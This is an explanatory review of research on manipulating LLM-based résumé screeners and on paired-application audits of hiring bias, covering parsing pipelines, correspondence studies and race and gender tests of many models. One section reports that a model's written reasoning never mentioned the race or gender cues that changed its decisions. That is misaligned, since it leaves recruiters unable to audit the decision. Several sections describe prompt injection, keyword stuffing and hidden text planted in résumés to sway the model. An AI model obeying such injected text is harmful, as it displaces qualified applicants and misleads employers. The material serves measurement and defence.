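# Paired-application experiments as a test of whether LLM hiring tools can be manipulated

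## How LLM résumé screeners work and what it means to manipulate one

A résumé screener is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applications, either before a human reader sees them or alongside one. Many current screeners use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that can summarise, classify or grade documents according to written instructions. The model receives both the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé as text, and some applicants try to exploit this by adding their own instructions to the résumé. Others fill their résumés with words from the job advertisement, or put text in the file that people do not see. Researchers study how well these additions work by comparing applications that differ in only one respect, a method taken from research on hiring discrimination.

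### From upload to shortlist

Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job in a company's accounts department and uploads a résumé as a two-column PDF. The file goes into the applicant tracking system (ATS), the software the employer uses to receive, store and sort applications. A program has to extract the résumé's text before anything can score it.

*Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parser in Alibaba's HR platform extracts text from résumés. It converts every upload to PDF and collects the text stored in the file, along with its position on the page. It then turns each page into an image, masks the areas where it has already found stored text, and runs optical character recognition (software that reads words from pictures) on the rest. About 20% of résumés have multi-column layouts, and their text gets scrambled if a program reads from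 left to right and top to bottom. An image model therefore divides the page into blocks, and the software puts the blocks in order. This step determines whether the bookkeeper's job titles stay next to the right employers.

The next step, parsing, turns the running text into database fields and can use an LLM. Alibaba's system sends the text to a small LLM in three parallel requests, for contact details, work history and education. For long job descriptions, the model returns only line numbers and ordinary code copies those lines from the source, so the model cannot paraphrase them. A final check discards any entry whose key details, such as the employer and job title, do not appear in the document. This catches details the model invented, but it doesn't protect against text the applicant added, because that text is in the document.

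The next step is matching résumés to the job. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), early ATSs scored a résumé by how often exact terms occurred in it. This gave applicants an obvious reason to repeat those terms. Newer systems also compare meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that combines the two methods. It searches a standing pool of candidates rather than the applicants for a single opening, but the steps are similar. An LLM rewrites job orders and résumés into the same set of fields. The software removes candidates who live too far away, ranks the others by meaning and by keywords, and applies business rules on availability, certificates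 and clients' exclusions.

To merge the two rankings, the software gives each candidate 1/(k + rank) from each list and adds the results, where k is a constant, commonly 60. A candidate ranked 40th on both lists gets 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020. If extra keywords lift that candidate to first on the keyword list without changing the ranking by meaning, the total becomes 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. A candidate ranked tenth on both lists is still ahead, with 0.029. Extra keywords can therefore still raise a candidate's combined rank, though by less than in a system that only counts terms. The version that ManpowerGroup deploys also uses another model to reorder the results.

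In other systems, the LLM makes the assessment itself. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. A parser removed names and contact details and sorted each résumé into standard sections, and an LLM then scored the applicant's fit on criteria such as relevant experience, skills and education. *ConFit v3* (2026) gives an LLM several résumés at once, with instructions to check the mandatory requirements, compare the candidates and return a ranking. When the model ranks a group instead of scoring résumés one at a time, the bookkeeper's result depends on the other applicants' résumés as well as her own.

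Finally, a recruiter looks at some or all of the applications. The recruiter may open the original file or work mainly from the extracted fields and the score, which do not always match the file. An extraction program collects the characters stored in a file even if they are not legible on the page. Many mismatches are accidental, because unusual fonts and encodings garble words and a program without image recognition misses text inside a picture. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a human reader does not see. Alibaba's parser uses image recognition to fill gaps, but the steps that Zhu and colleagues describe do not include comparing the stored text with the visible page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a detector that makes this comparison. It gives a model the page images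 and the extracted text, and prompts the model to identify what occurs only in the text and judge whether the discrepancy looks deliberate.

### How many employers use AI screening

In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, a US professional association for human resources staff, 16% of HR professionals used AI to read applications, extract qualifications and rank candidates, and 11% used engines that match candidates to openings. More broadly, 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. In organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% of HR departments used AI, compared with 33% in organisations with fewer than 100. Large employers also tend to receive more applications, so the share of applications that pass through an AI screener is probably higher than 16%.

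These estimates come from a panel that was not weighted to match the population of employers. SHRM's description of its method gives 1,722 participants, but the text of its main report gives 1,908. Even so, SHRM's figure is a better guide than the much higher ones from companies that sell to job seekers or recruiters. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and members of hiring teams, and 58% reported using AI to screen résumés. HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* gives a figure of 43%. SHRM asked HR staff about a specific task, which may explain part of the gap. None of the three figures separates LLMs from other kinds of AI.

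How much the software decides on its own is even less certain. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* summarises a Resume Genius survey in which only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screens out some candidates under rules people set. HR Dive cites another survey, in which 26% required human oversight of every rejection. Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the questions were worded. For example, a form that turns away everyone without a work permit rejects people automatically, but it follows a rule a person wrote, so a respondent could reasonably count it either way.

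Whether people notice the effects of manipulation depends on which résumés they read. A recruiter who reads the whole shortlist may notice an unqualified applicant who got there through text added to the résumé. The qualified applicant who lost that place is further down the list, and perhaps nobody reads that far.

### Manipulability as a comparison

Manipulability is how far a screener's decision changes when the résumé's text changes but the applicant's real qualifications do not. To measure it, a researcher needs to submit two versions of one applicant's résumé for the same job. A high score for a weak candidate is not enough to show manipulability, since the screener might be inaccurate.

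Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, put the comparison in a formula. Their screener f takes a job description J and a résumé R and returns one of three levels: 0 for no match, 1 for a potential match and 2 for a strong match. If R′ is the altered résumé, the effect is

Δ = level(f(J, R′)) − level(f(J, R)),

and the manipulation succeeds if Δ is greater than zero. The coarse scale has consequences. A résumé that already stands at level 2 cannot rise, and an improvement within a level does not register.

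Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measure changes in rank instead. An LLM ranks ten résumés, and the effect is the applicant's rank without the added text minus the rank with it, so a move from seventh to third counts as a gain of four. They shuffle the résumés in every round and average over 100 rounds when one applicant adds text. The order of the résumés can affect an LLM's ranking, and the same model may answer differently on another run, so a researcher with a single pair of results could mistake this variation for an effect of the text. The measure is also relative, since one applicant can gain a place only if another loses one.

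The comparison alone does not separate manipulation from honest tailoring. Suppose the bookkeeper's résumé mentions three years of paying suppliers' invoices, and the advertisement asks for experience in "accounts payable", the usual name for that work. If she adopts the advertisement's term, her score may rise while her qualifications stay the same, but the new wording is true and makes her experience easier to find. If she instead lists an accounting program she has never used, her score may rise for a skill she lacks. An instruction telling the model to favour her would contain no information about her work.

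A score that rises after the honest change shows that the screener handles synonyms badly. Yashwant and colleagues describe this as a known fault of keyword systems, which could fail to connect "installation of public lighting networks" with "street lighting maintenance". It would be odd to blame the applicant for working around it. Baxi and colleagues define prompt injection in résumés as self-promotional text that introduces no new qualifications and aims to influence the model. The bookkeeper's honest synonym introduces no new qualifications either, so the definition depends largely on the applicant's purpose, which a screener cannot observe. The experiment by Baxi and colleagues largely avoids this problem because the added text is either bare praise or an instruction, and neither is evidence of ability.

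Outside the laboratory, people dispute where tailoring ends. Eva Chan, a career expert at Resume Genius, told CPA Practice Advisor that applicants should make their skills and experience clearly match the posting. That is ordinary advice if the skills are real, but it is harder to apply to a program that the bookkeeper used once on a course. AI-written résumés raise a different problem. In a survey of 600 US hiring managers reported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated résumé or cover letter. Chan thinks applicants should be free to use AI, since "employers can't have it both ways". The same article, *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026), reports that 86% of hiring managers expect AI to make it harder to verify whether application materials reflect a candidate's skills. Their worry applies even when every line is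 true, because a screener that prefers the polished version of an unchanged record is still manipulable under the definition.

### Content and concealment

An applicant who adds text chooses what it contains and whether a human reader can see it. The text may be an injected instruction, which tells the model how to judge the applicant. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model processes to change what the model does. The text may also be keyword stuffing, which means adding terms from the advertisement to raise a match score, whether or not the applicant has the skills. Or it may be a false claim, such as a job the applicant never held. Each of these can be visible or hidden.

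The effect of a résumé's content depends on the screening step that processes it. Keyword stuffing can raise a score in software that merely counts words, without an LLM. An injected instruction can work only if a model follows it, and the model's task probably matters too. If an LLM grades applicants, an instruction it follows can directly affect the decision. In a system like ManpowerGroup's, where the LLM only fills in fields, the instruction may fit no field or end up as meaningless text in one.

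Hiding text in a résumé mainly affects the people who read it. If a researcher gives an LLM only the résumé's plain text, a hidden sentence is the same input as a visible one, so hiding it cannot change the score. In a complete hiring process, hiding it can change the outcome, because a recruiter who sees an instruction to the software may reject the applicant for it. Hiding can also work against the applicant, because a system that reads only page images would miss the text, and a detector might flag it.

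Studies often vary one of these choices and leave the other fixed. Baxi and colleagues compare two kinds of content, placed near the top or the bottom of the résumé, but they do not vary concealment or include a human reviewer. Mu and colleagues test four kinds of content in each of four positions, for 16 conditions. Their keyword condition always uses hidden keywords, so they do not test the same words in plain view. Zhang and colleagues look only for hidden text, which they found in about 1% of real résumés. They distinguish instructions from what they call data injection, such as a concealed list of skills, but count both as prompt injection. Baxi and colleagues use "prompt injection" for a sentence of praise. Rates and effects reported for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to quite different texts.

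### The link to tests for discrimination

Researchers can test these effects on real employers with an existing method, the correspondence study. In this type of field experiment, they send employers fictitious applications with randomised features and compare the replies. The usual outcome is the callback, a positive reply such as an invitation to interview. In the best-known example, which Anzenberg and colleagues summarise, Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical résumés with African American names. In a paired design, researchers send two applications that differ in only one feature to the same opening. To test whether a hiring tool can be manipulated, they can vary a piece of résumé text instead of the name.

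Tests for discrimination and tests for manipulability both hold qualifications constant and attribute a difference in outcomes to the one feature that varies. The first measure whether employers treat equally qualified people differently because of the group they appear to belong to, while the second measure whether one person can get a different result by changing the document. A screener can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, Eightfold's parser removes names before scoring, so changing only the name should not change the model's input, but a list of added skills would still reach the model.

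Hidden text also has fewer ways to affect a hiring decision than a name does. A name can influence the software and, unless the employer masks it, every person who later opens the file. Hidden text can influence a callback only if software extracts it and affects which applications a recruiter opens. If hidden text makes no difference in a field experiment, the screeners may have resisted it, or many of the employers may have had no AI screener at all, which is a serious possibility given SHRM's figures.

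## What correspondence studies of employers have measured

Most of what is known about paired-application experiments comes from research on racial discrimination. In three American studies, researchers sent employers a total of about 125,000 fictitious applications. These studies show how the method works, how large the effects tend to be and what can distort them.

### Three experiments

The earliest study covered here is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, mostly by fax. They built their résumés from real ones that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details and used each résumé in the other city, changing the schools and employers to match.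 They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group and added qualifications, such as a certificate or a foreign language, to the stronger ones.

Each advertisement usually received four résumés, two strong and two weak. One strong and one weak résumé, chosen at random, had a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two had a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% led to a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The economists estimated that an applicant would need about eight more years of experience to increase their chance of a callback by the same amount.

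Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), examined whether discrimination is concentrated in particular companies. From 2019 to 2021 they applied for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 of the largest US employers. They aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 jobs per company, with each job in a different county. They sent the eight applications in four pairs, each with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

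The gap varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one company in a list of that length. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Similarly, if a sentence added to a résumé helped at some employers and hurt at others, the average might show no effect.

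For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 advertisements on an online job board in the spring and summer of 2016 and 2017. Callback rates were 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men than for White men, and 1.4 points lower for Black women. The gap for Black men was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. The researchers could randomise names but not the kind of work, so something else about management jobs may explain the larger gap.

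| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001–2002 | 2019–2021 | 2016–2017 |
| Route to the employer | Newspaper advertisements, mostly by fax | Companies' own hiring websites | Online job board |
| Openings | 1,323 | 11,114 | 9,220 |
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 | 36,880 |
| Applications per opening | Usually 4 | Up to 8 | 4 |
| Assignment of names | Half Black, half White at each opening | One Black, one White in each pair | Independent for each résumé |
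| Overall callback rate | 8% | 24% | 15% |
| Racial gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points (Black and White men) |

The gaps are fairly similar in percentage points but very different as ratios. Applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks in the 2004 study, about 9% more in the 2022 study and, among men, about 15% more in the 2026 study. Much of the variation in the ratios comes from differences in the overall callback rate, because a two-point gap is proportionally larger when the rate is 8% than when it is 24%.

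Two of the studies also measured how qualifications on fictitious résumés affect callbacks. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, an internship in sales or client work raised callbacks by 1.1 points, a combination of programming and data-analysis skills by 1.0 and study abroad by 0.8. A listed grade average, a quantitative internship and a minor in mathematics had no detectable effect. Kline and colleagues found no effect of a two-year college degree. Extra keywords may well affect human readers no more than the sales or client-work internship did, and researchers need large samples to detect effects of about one point.

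### Randomisation and the résumé template

Assigning names to résumés at random lets researchers attribute the gap in callbacks to the name. Résumés differ in many other ways that affect callbacks, but random assignment evens out those differences over many applications. In their Boston and Chicago experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent the same résumé sometimes under a White-sounding name and sometimes under a Black-sounding one. They occasionally added a specific software program to a résumé to suit an advertisement. This tailoring, which is the kind a test of manipulability would examine, did not bias their result because they drew the names afterwards.

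Researchers insert the randomised features into a template résumé, which has to look realistic without tying those features together. If every applicant called Jamal had also attended the same university, nobody could tell whether employers were responding to the name or the university. Braun and colleagues therefore drew almost every characteristic separately. Kline and colleagues filled in each company's online form and, where possible, also uploaded a PDF résumé in a layout from a database. Layout can change what a parser extracts, so it matters more to a test of résumé text than to a test of names, where it probably matters little.

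Researchers must also keep employers from noticing the experiment. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs. Braun and colleagues sent at most one résumé a day to each advertisement and listed a different university on each résumé. They also skipped employers that required their own application form, which may have excluded many companies with elaborate screening software. Avoiding detection is harder in a study of résumé text, because making two résumés more alike gives a cleaner comparison but also makes the pair easier for an employer to spot.

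### Paired and unpaired designs

Callback rates differ far more between openings than between applicants' names. In the data from Braun and colleagues, the rate was 5% for business and financial jobs and 25% for sales jobs. In a paired design, both versions of an application go to the same opening, so these differences cancel out. In an unpaired design, each opening receives one application, or several whose features the researchers draw independently. Differences between openings then add noise, although random assignment still balances them on average.

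Braun and colleagues assigned names to applications independently, so some advertisements received no Black-sounding names and others received several. They could still compare applicants within an advertisement by using a regression that gives each advertisement its own baseline callback rate, but some advertisements contribute nothing to a particular comparison because they lack applicants from one of the groups being compared.

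Even in a paired design, most openings provide little evidence of whether employers favor one group. Of the 1,323 advertisements in the Boston and Chicago experiment, 1,103 produced no callbacks, and another 63 produced equal numbers for both groups. White-sounding names received more callbacks at 111 advertisements and Black-sounding names at 46. If names made no difference, these 157 uneven results should have split about equally. In a study with two applications per opening, a pair in which one application succeeds and the other fails is called discordant. The number of discordant pairs largely determines how small a difference the study can detect.

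A single uneven result is weak evidence about an employer. Some uneven results would occur by chance, so the 46 advertisements where Black-sounding names did better do not show that 46 employers preferred Black applicants. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show that what researchers can learn about differences between jobs depends on how many applications they send to each one. With several applications per job, researchers can calculate the minimum share of jobs that must be discriminating to produce the observed pattern. In Kline and Walters's later experiment with Rose, this minimum was 7% of all jobs and 20% of jobs at the 23 companies on their list.

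However, applications sent to the same opening may affect each other's chances. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, found such effects in data from existing experiments. Suppose an opening receives two applications with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names. Each applicant with a White-sounding name competes with one White-sounding and two Black-sounding names, while each applicant with a Black-sounding name competes with two White-sounding names and one Black-sounding name. The two groups therefore differ in both the applicant's own name and one competitor's name.

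In an earlier draft, Phillips (2017) expressed this in a formula. Let β be the direct effect of a feature on the applicant who has it, and δβ the effect on that applicant when one competitor has the feature instead. A paired design measures

β − δβ.

If a Black-sounding name directly lowers an applicant's chances by four points and δ is 0.25, the study measures a gap of only three points. A positive δ means that applicants' chances rise and fall together, perhaps because one weak application makes the employer doubt the whole pool. A negative δ means that applicants compete for a fixed number of interviews, so the study overstates the direct effect.

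Phillips tested which happens in practice using features that earlier researchers had assigned independently, such as the applicant's neighbourhood in the Boston and Chicago experiment. Applicants received more callbacks when their competitors were stronger, so δ was positive. In the published version, correcting for this raises measured discrimination by 30% on average, under assumptions that are hard to test. Phillips recommends sending one application per opening, or drawing each applicant's features independently. Simulations in the draft suggest that researchers would lose little precision compared with the bias they would avoid.

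Braun and colleagues tested whether callbacks depended on the names of the other applicants and found no sign that they did. This is reassuring but not decisive, because effects between applicants are usually smaller than direct effects and harder to detect.

The direction could well be different for an LLM that ranks résumés against each other. If added text moves one version of a résumé up the list, it may push the other version down, and the difference between them would exaggerate the text's effect for a single applicant. Researchers can avoid this in the laboratory by giving the model each version separately, but they cannot control which résumés an employer's software compares.

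### What a callback measures

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, which they call a crude outcome because they could not observe who would have been hired or at what wage. They expected fewer interviews to mean fewer job offers, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Braun and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. A gap in callbacks may overstate the gap in employment, because missing an interview means missing a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. But one study they cite found larger racial differences in job offers than in callbacks.

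The three experiments also used different definitions of a callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted invitations to interview, Braun and colleagues included requests for more information, and Kline and colleagues counted any attempt to contact the applicant within 30 days. These definitions may account for some of the difference in overall callback rates.

The objection is weaker when the question is whether a screener can be manipulated. Screening happens before the callback, so a later outcome would also reflect the interviewer's decision. A callback still combines the software's decision with that of anyone who reads the application afterwards. It can also overstate the benefit to the applicant, because someone who gets an interview by listing a skill they lack may be rejected once the interviewer asks about it.

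### Differences that employers imagine

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman also objected that callbacks can differ between two groups with the same qualifications on paper and the same average ability if employers believe that ability varies more in one group than in the other. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains how this belief alone can produce the gap.

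Suppose an employer invites every applicant whose total quality exceeds a fixed standard, and the fictitious résumés show quality one unit below that standard. Applicants then need more than one unit of unseen quality to pass. If unseen quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B, about 16% of group A and 11% of group B will pass. If the résumés are instead one unit above the standard, about 84% of group A and 89% of group B will pass. The gap reverses even though the employer applies the same standard to both groups and penalises neither.

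Neumark's correction uses résumés that also vary in qualifications such as experience. It assumes that a given qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived quality in both groups. If the qualification changes callbacks less in one group, the correction attributes this to greater variation in unseen quality in that group, which allows researchers to separate the effect of variation from discrimination. The method also assumes a fixed hiring standard and a normal distribution of unseen quality.

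The correction assumes that employers give Black and White applicants equal credit for the same qualifications, which is open to dispute. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. Employers may have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, or they may have believed that Black applicants' unseen quality varied more. Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications, because if it holds, all of them should point to the same difference in variation.

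Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied the correction to ten earlier experiments. The results from the four housing studies held up, but in the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This weakens the evidence of discrimination in hiring, although an estimate that loses significance may only have become less precise.

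The objection applies less directly to hidden text, because a recruiter who cannot see the text has no reason to think the two applicants differ. But the example shows why the quality of the test résumé matters. Added text can change the outcome only for an applicant near the standard, so a study using very weak or very strong résumés may find no effect even if the screener is easy to manipulate.

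### What else a name conveys

Employers may respond to more than race in a name, such as an association with poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the average education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. They found no statistically significant differences in callbacks between first names within each combination, or between last names within each race. This supports the view that employers responded mainly to race and sex. Braun and colleagues had only two full names per group, which makes such a check much weaker, although they chose first names of similar popularity and relied on surveys of how people perceive them.

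Employers may also overlook a name or fail to associate it with a race, which would make the measured gap too small. And people with distinctive names are not representative of everyone in their group, so the result is strictly about names.

The effect of résumé text on callbacks is similarly hard to interpret. One recruiter might read a visible list of keywords as a sign of skill and another as a sign of desperation, and the callback rate would combine both reactions.

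### The role of automated screening

None of these experiments provides much evidence about LLM screeners, because the most recent data are from 2021, before employers widely used generative AI in hiring. In TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*, Patrick Kline said he did not believe automation played a major role in the bias his team observed, because the high response rate suggested that people had reviewed many of the résumés. He also thought it "extremely unlikely that any automated screen is actually using the names" to reject applicants. Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, a sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was less sure. He noted that companies already used machine learning at the time, and that algorithms might pick up names along with other variables related to race.

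The experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether automated screening contributed to the racial gaps. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider to run their hiring website. If the providers' software had caused the gaps, companies with the same provider should have had similar gaps. The standard deviation of the gaps was only about 0.6 points across providers, compared with 1.9 across companies. Kline and colleagues conclude that providers explain 0.1% of the variation between companies, but this appears to be a decimal error, since their own standard deviations imply about 10%. Even 10% is a small share, but companies can configure the same provider's software differently, so the comparison cannot rule out a role for automated screening.

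Kline's reasons also concern only names, not how screeners respond to added keywords.

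## Paired-résumé experiments on LLM screeners: race and gender

Researchers can also give paired applications to a language model without involving an employer. They know that software made every decision, and they can run tens of thousands of pairs without taking up recruiters' time. Most of these experiments vary the applicant's race or gender. The results disagree, sometimes about which group a model favours, and the causes of the disagreement would also affect a test of résumé text.

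### Teaching applications and text-matching models

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed using correspondence experiments to audit hiring algorithms. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. An LLM read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then summarised the applicant's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

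They began by comparing the ratings of the real applicants by group, much as New York City's bias-audit law requires. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the result depended on which ratings counted as success. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted, White applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were about equal if a 3 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was biased, because the groups' qualifications may have differed.

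Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the names, titles and pronouns and drew the applicant's college at random from three comparable Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the applications. On average they rated women moderately higher than men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers left out the interview, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

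The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other jobs or applicants. They also pointed out that a system that deletes names before scoring would pass a test of names, even if it penalised a group because of other details in the application. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately.

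Another early experiment found the opposite on race. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which match résumés to jobs by meaning. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1%. These figures show how often one group came out ahead, but not by how much. A small but consistent difference in similarity could produce them and still move few applicants on or off a shortlist.

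Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, studied that practical effect for a ranking system of the same general type, although they did not vary race. Most of the team works at ManpowerGroup. Using 100 base candidates and five job orders, they added signs of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability to the résumés. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set. Results were borderline on two other measures, which tracked how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put qualified people first. One of these borderline results came from the neutral résumés, to which the team had added nothing, so a borderline result on such a measure is not in itself a sign of bias.

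### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues as closely as they could, with a model in place of the employer. They drew about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. For gender, they compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

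In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White applicants or men. "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Applicants advanced (race test) | White–Black gap, points | Only the White name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Male–female gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | 871 | 904 | +0.11 (ns) |
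| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 (ns) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
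| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the 24,024 tested. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, shows that a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. None of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, significantly favoured White applicants. Nine significantly favoured Black applicants, or seven after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

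Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, which adjusts a model's behavior after its initial training, first reversed the bias and then moved it towards zero as the methods improved. OpenAI's three main models in the table fit that account. But the 2023 generation consists of a single model, and other evidence from that period doesn't fit. Gaebler and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, and a version of GPT-3.5 that rated women and minority applicants higher. The type of model may matter as much as its age, since the two Llama models came out within months of each other and had very different racial gaps.

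The 2.12-point gap is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers, but the resemblance is partly superficial. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so White applicants advanced only about 2% more often than Black applicants, compared with about 9% more often in the field experiment. The prompt also gave the model little information about each job. It included the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but no list of requirements.

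Some of the changed decisions may have had nothing to do with race. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, and these split almost evenly between the two. The model may have responded to particular names, or its answers may have varied from one request to the next. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time and treated the decisions as fixed, so they did not send identical requests twice to check. They also do not explain why the same model advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test.

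### More detail about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger racial gaps when they told the models more about the employer. They first had each model read a résumé, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate, and decide whether to offer an interview. Racial gaps were about two points or less. They then kept the instructions and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by six to nine points, and a Mistral model's gap rose from two points to 11.

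When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, Meta's details no longer produced a measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. Every bias that appeared favoured Black or female candidates.

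The models' explanations did not reveal the effect of race or gender. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who read the explanations would have found nothing wrong, and the same could happen with a decision that depended on added text.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Karvonen and Marks describe these differences as mild, at 1–2%. Reporting race and gender separately, as Gao and colleagues do, can hide such differences. If a model favours Black women and penalises Black men, the average effect for Black applicants can be close to zero.

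### Names combined with other cues

A real résumé can signal an applicant's race and gender in several ways at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with a male and a female version for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The applicant's jobs, schooling and skills did not change. The versions differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.

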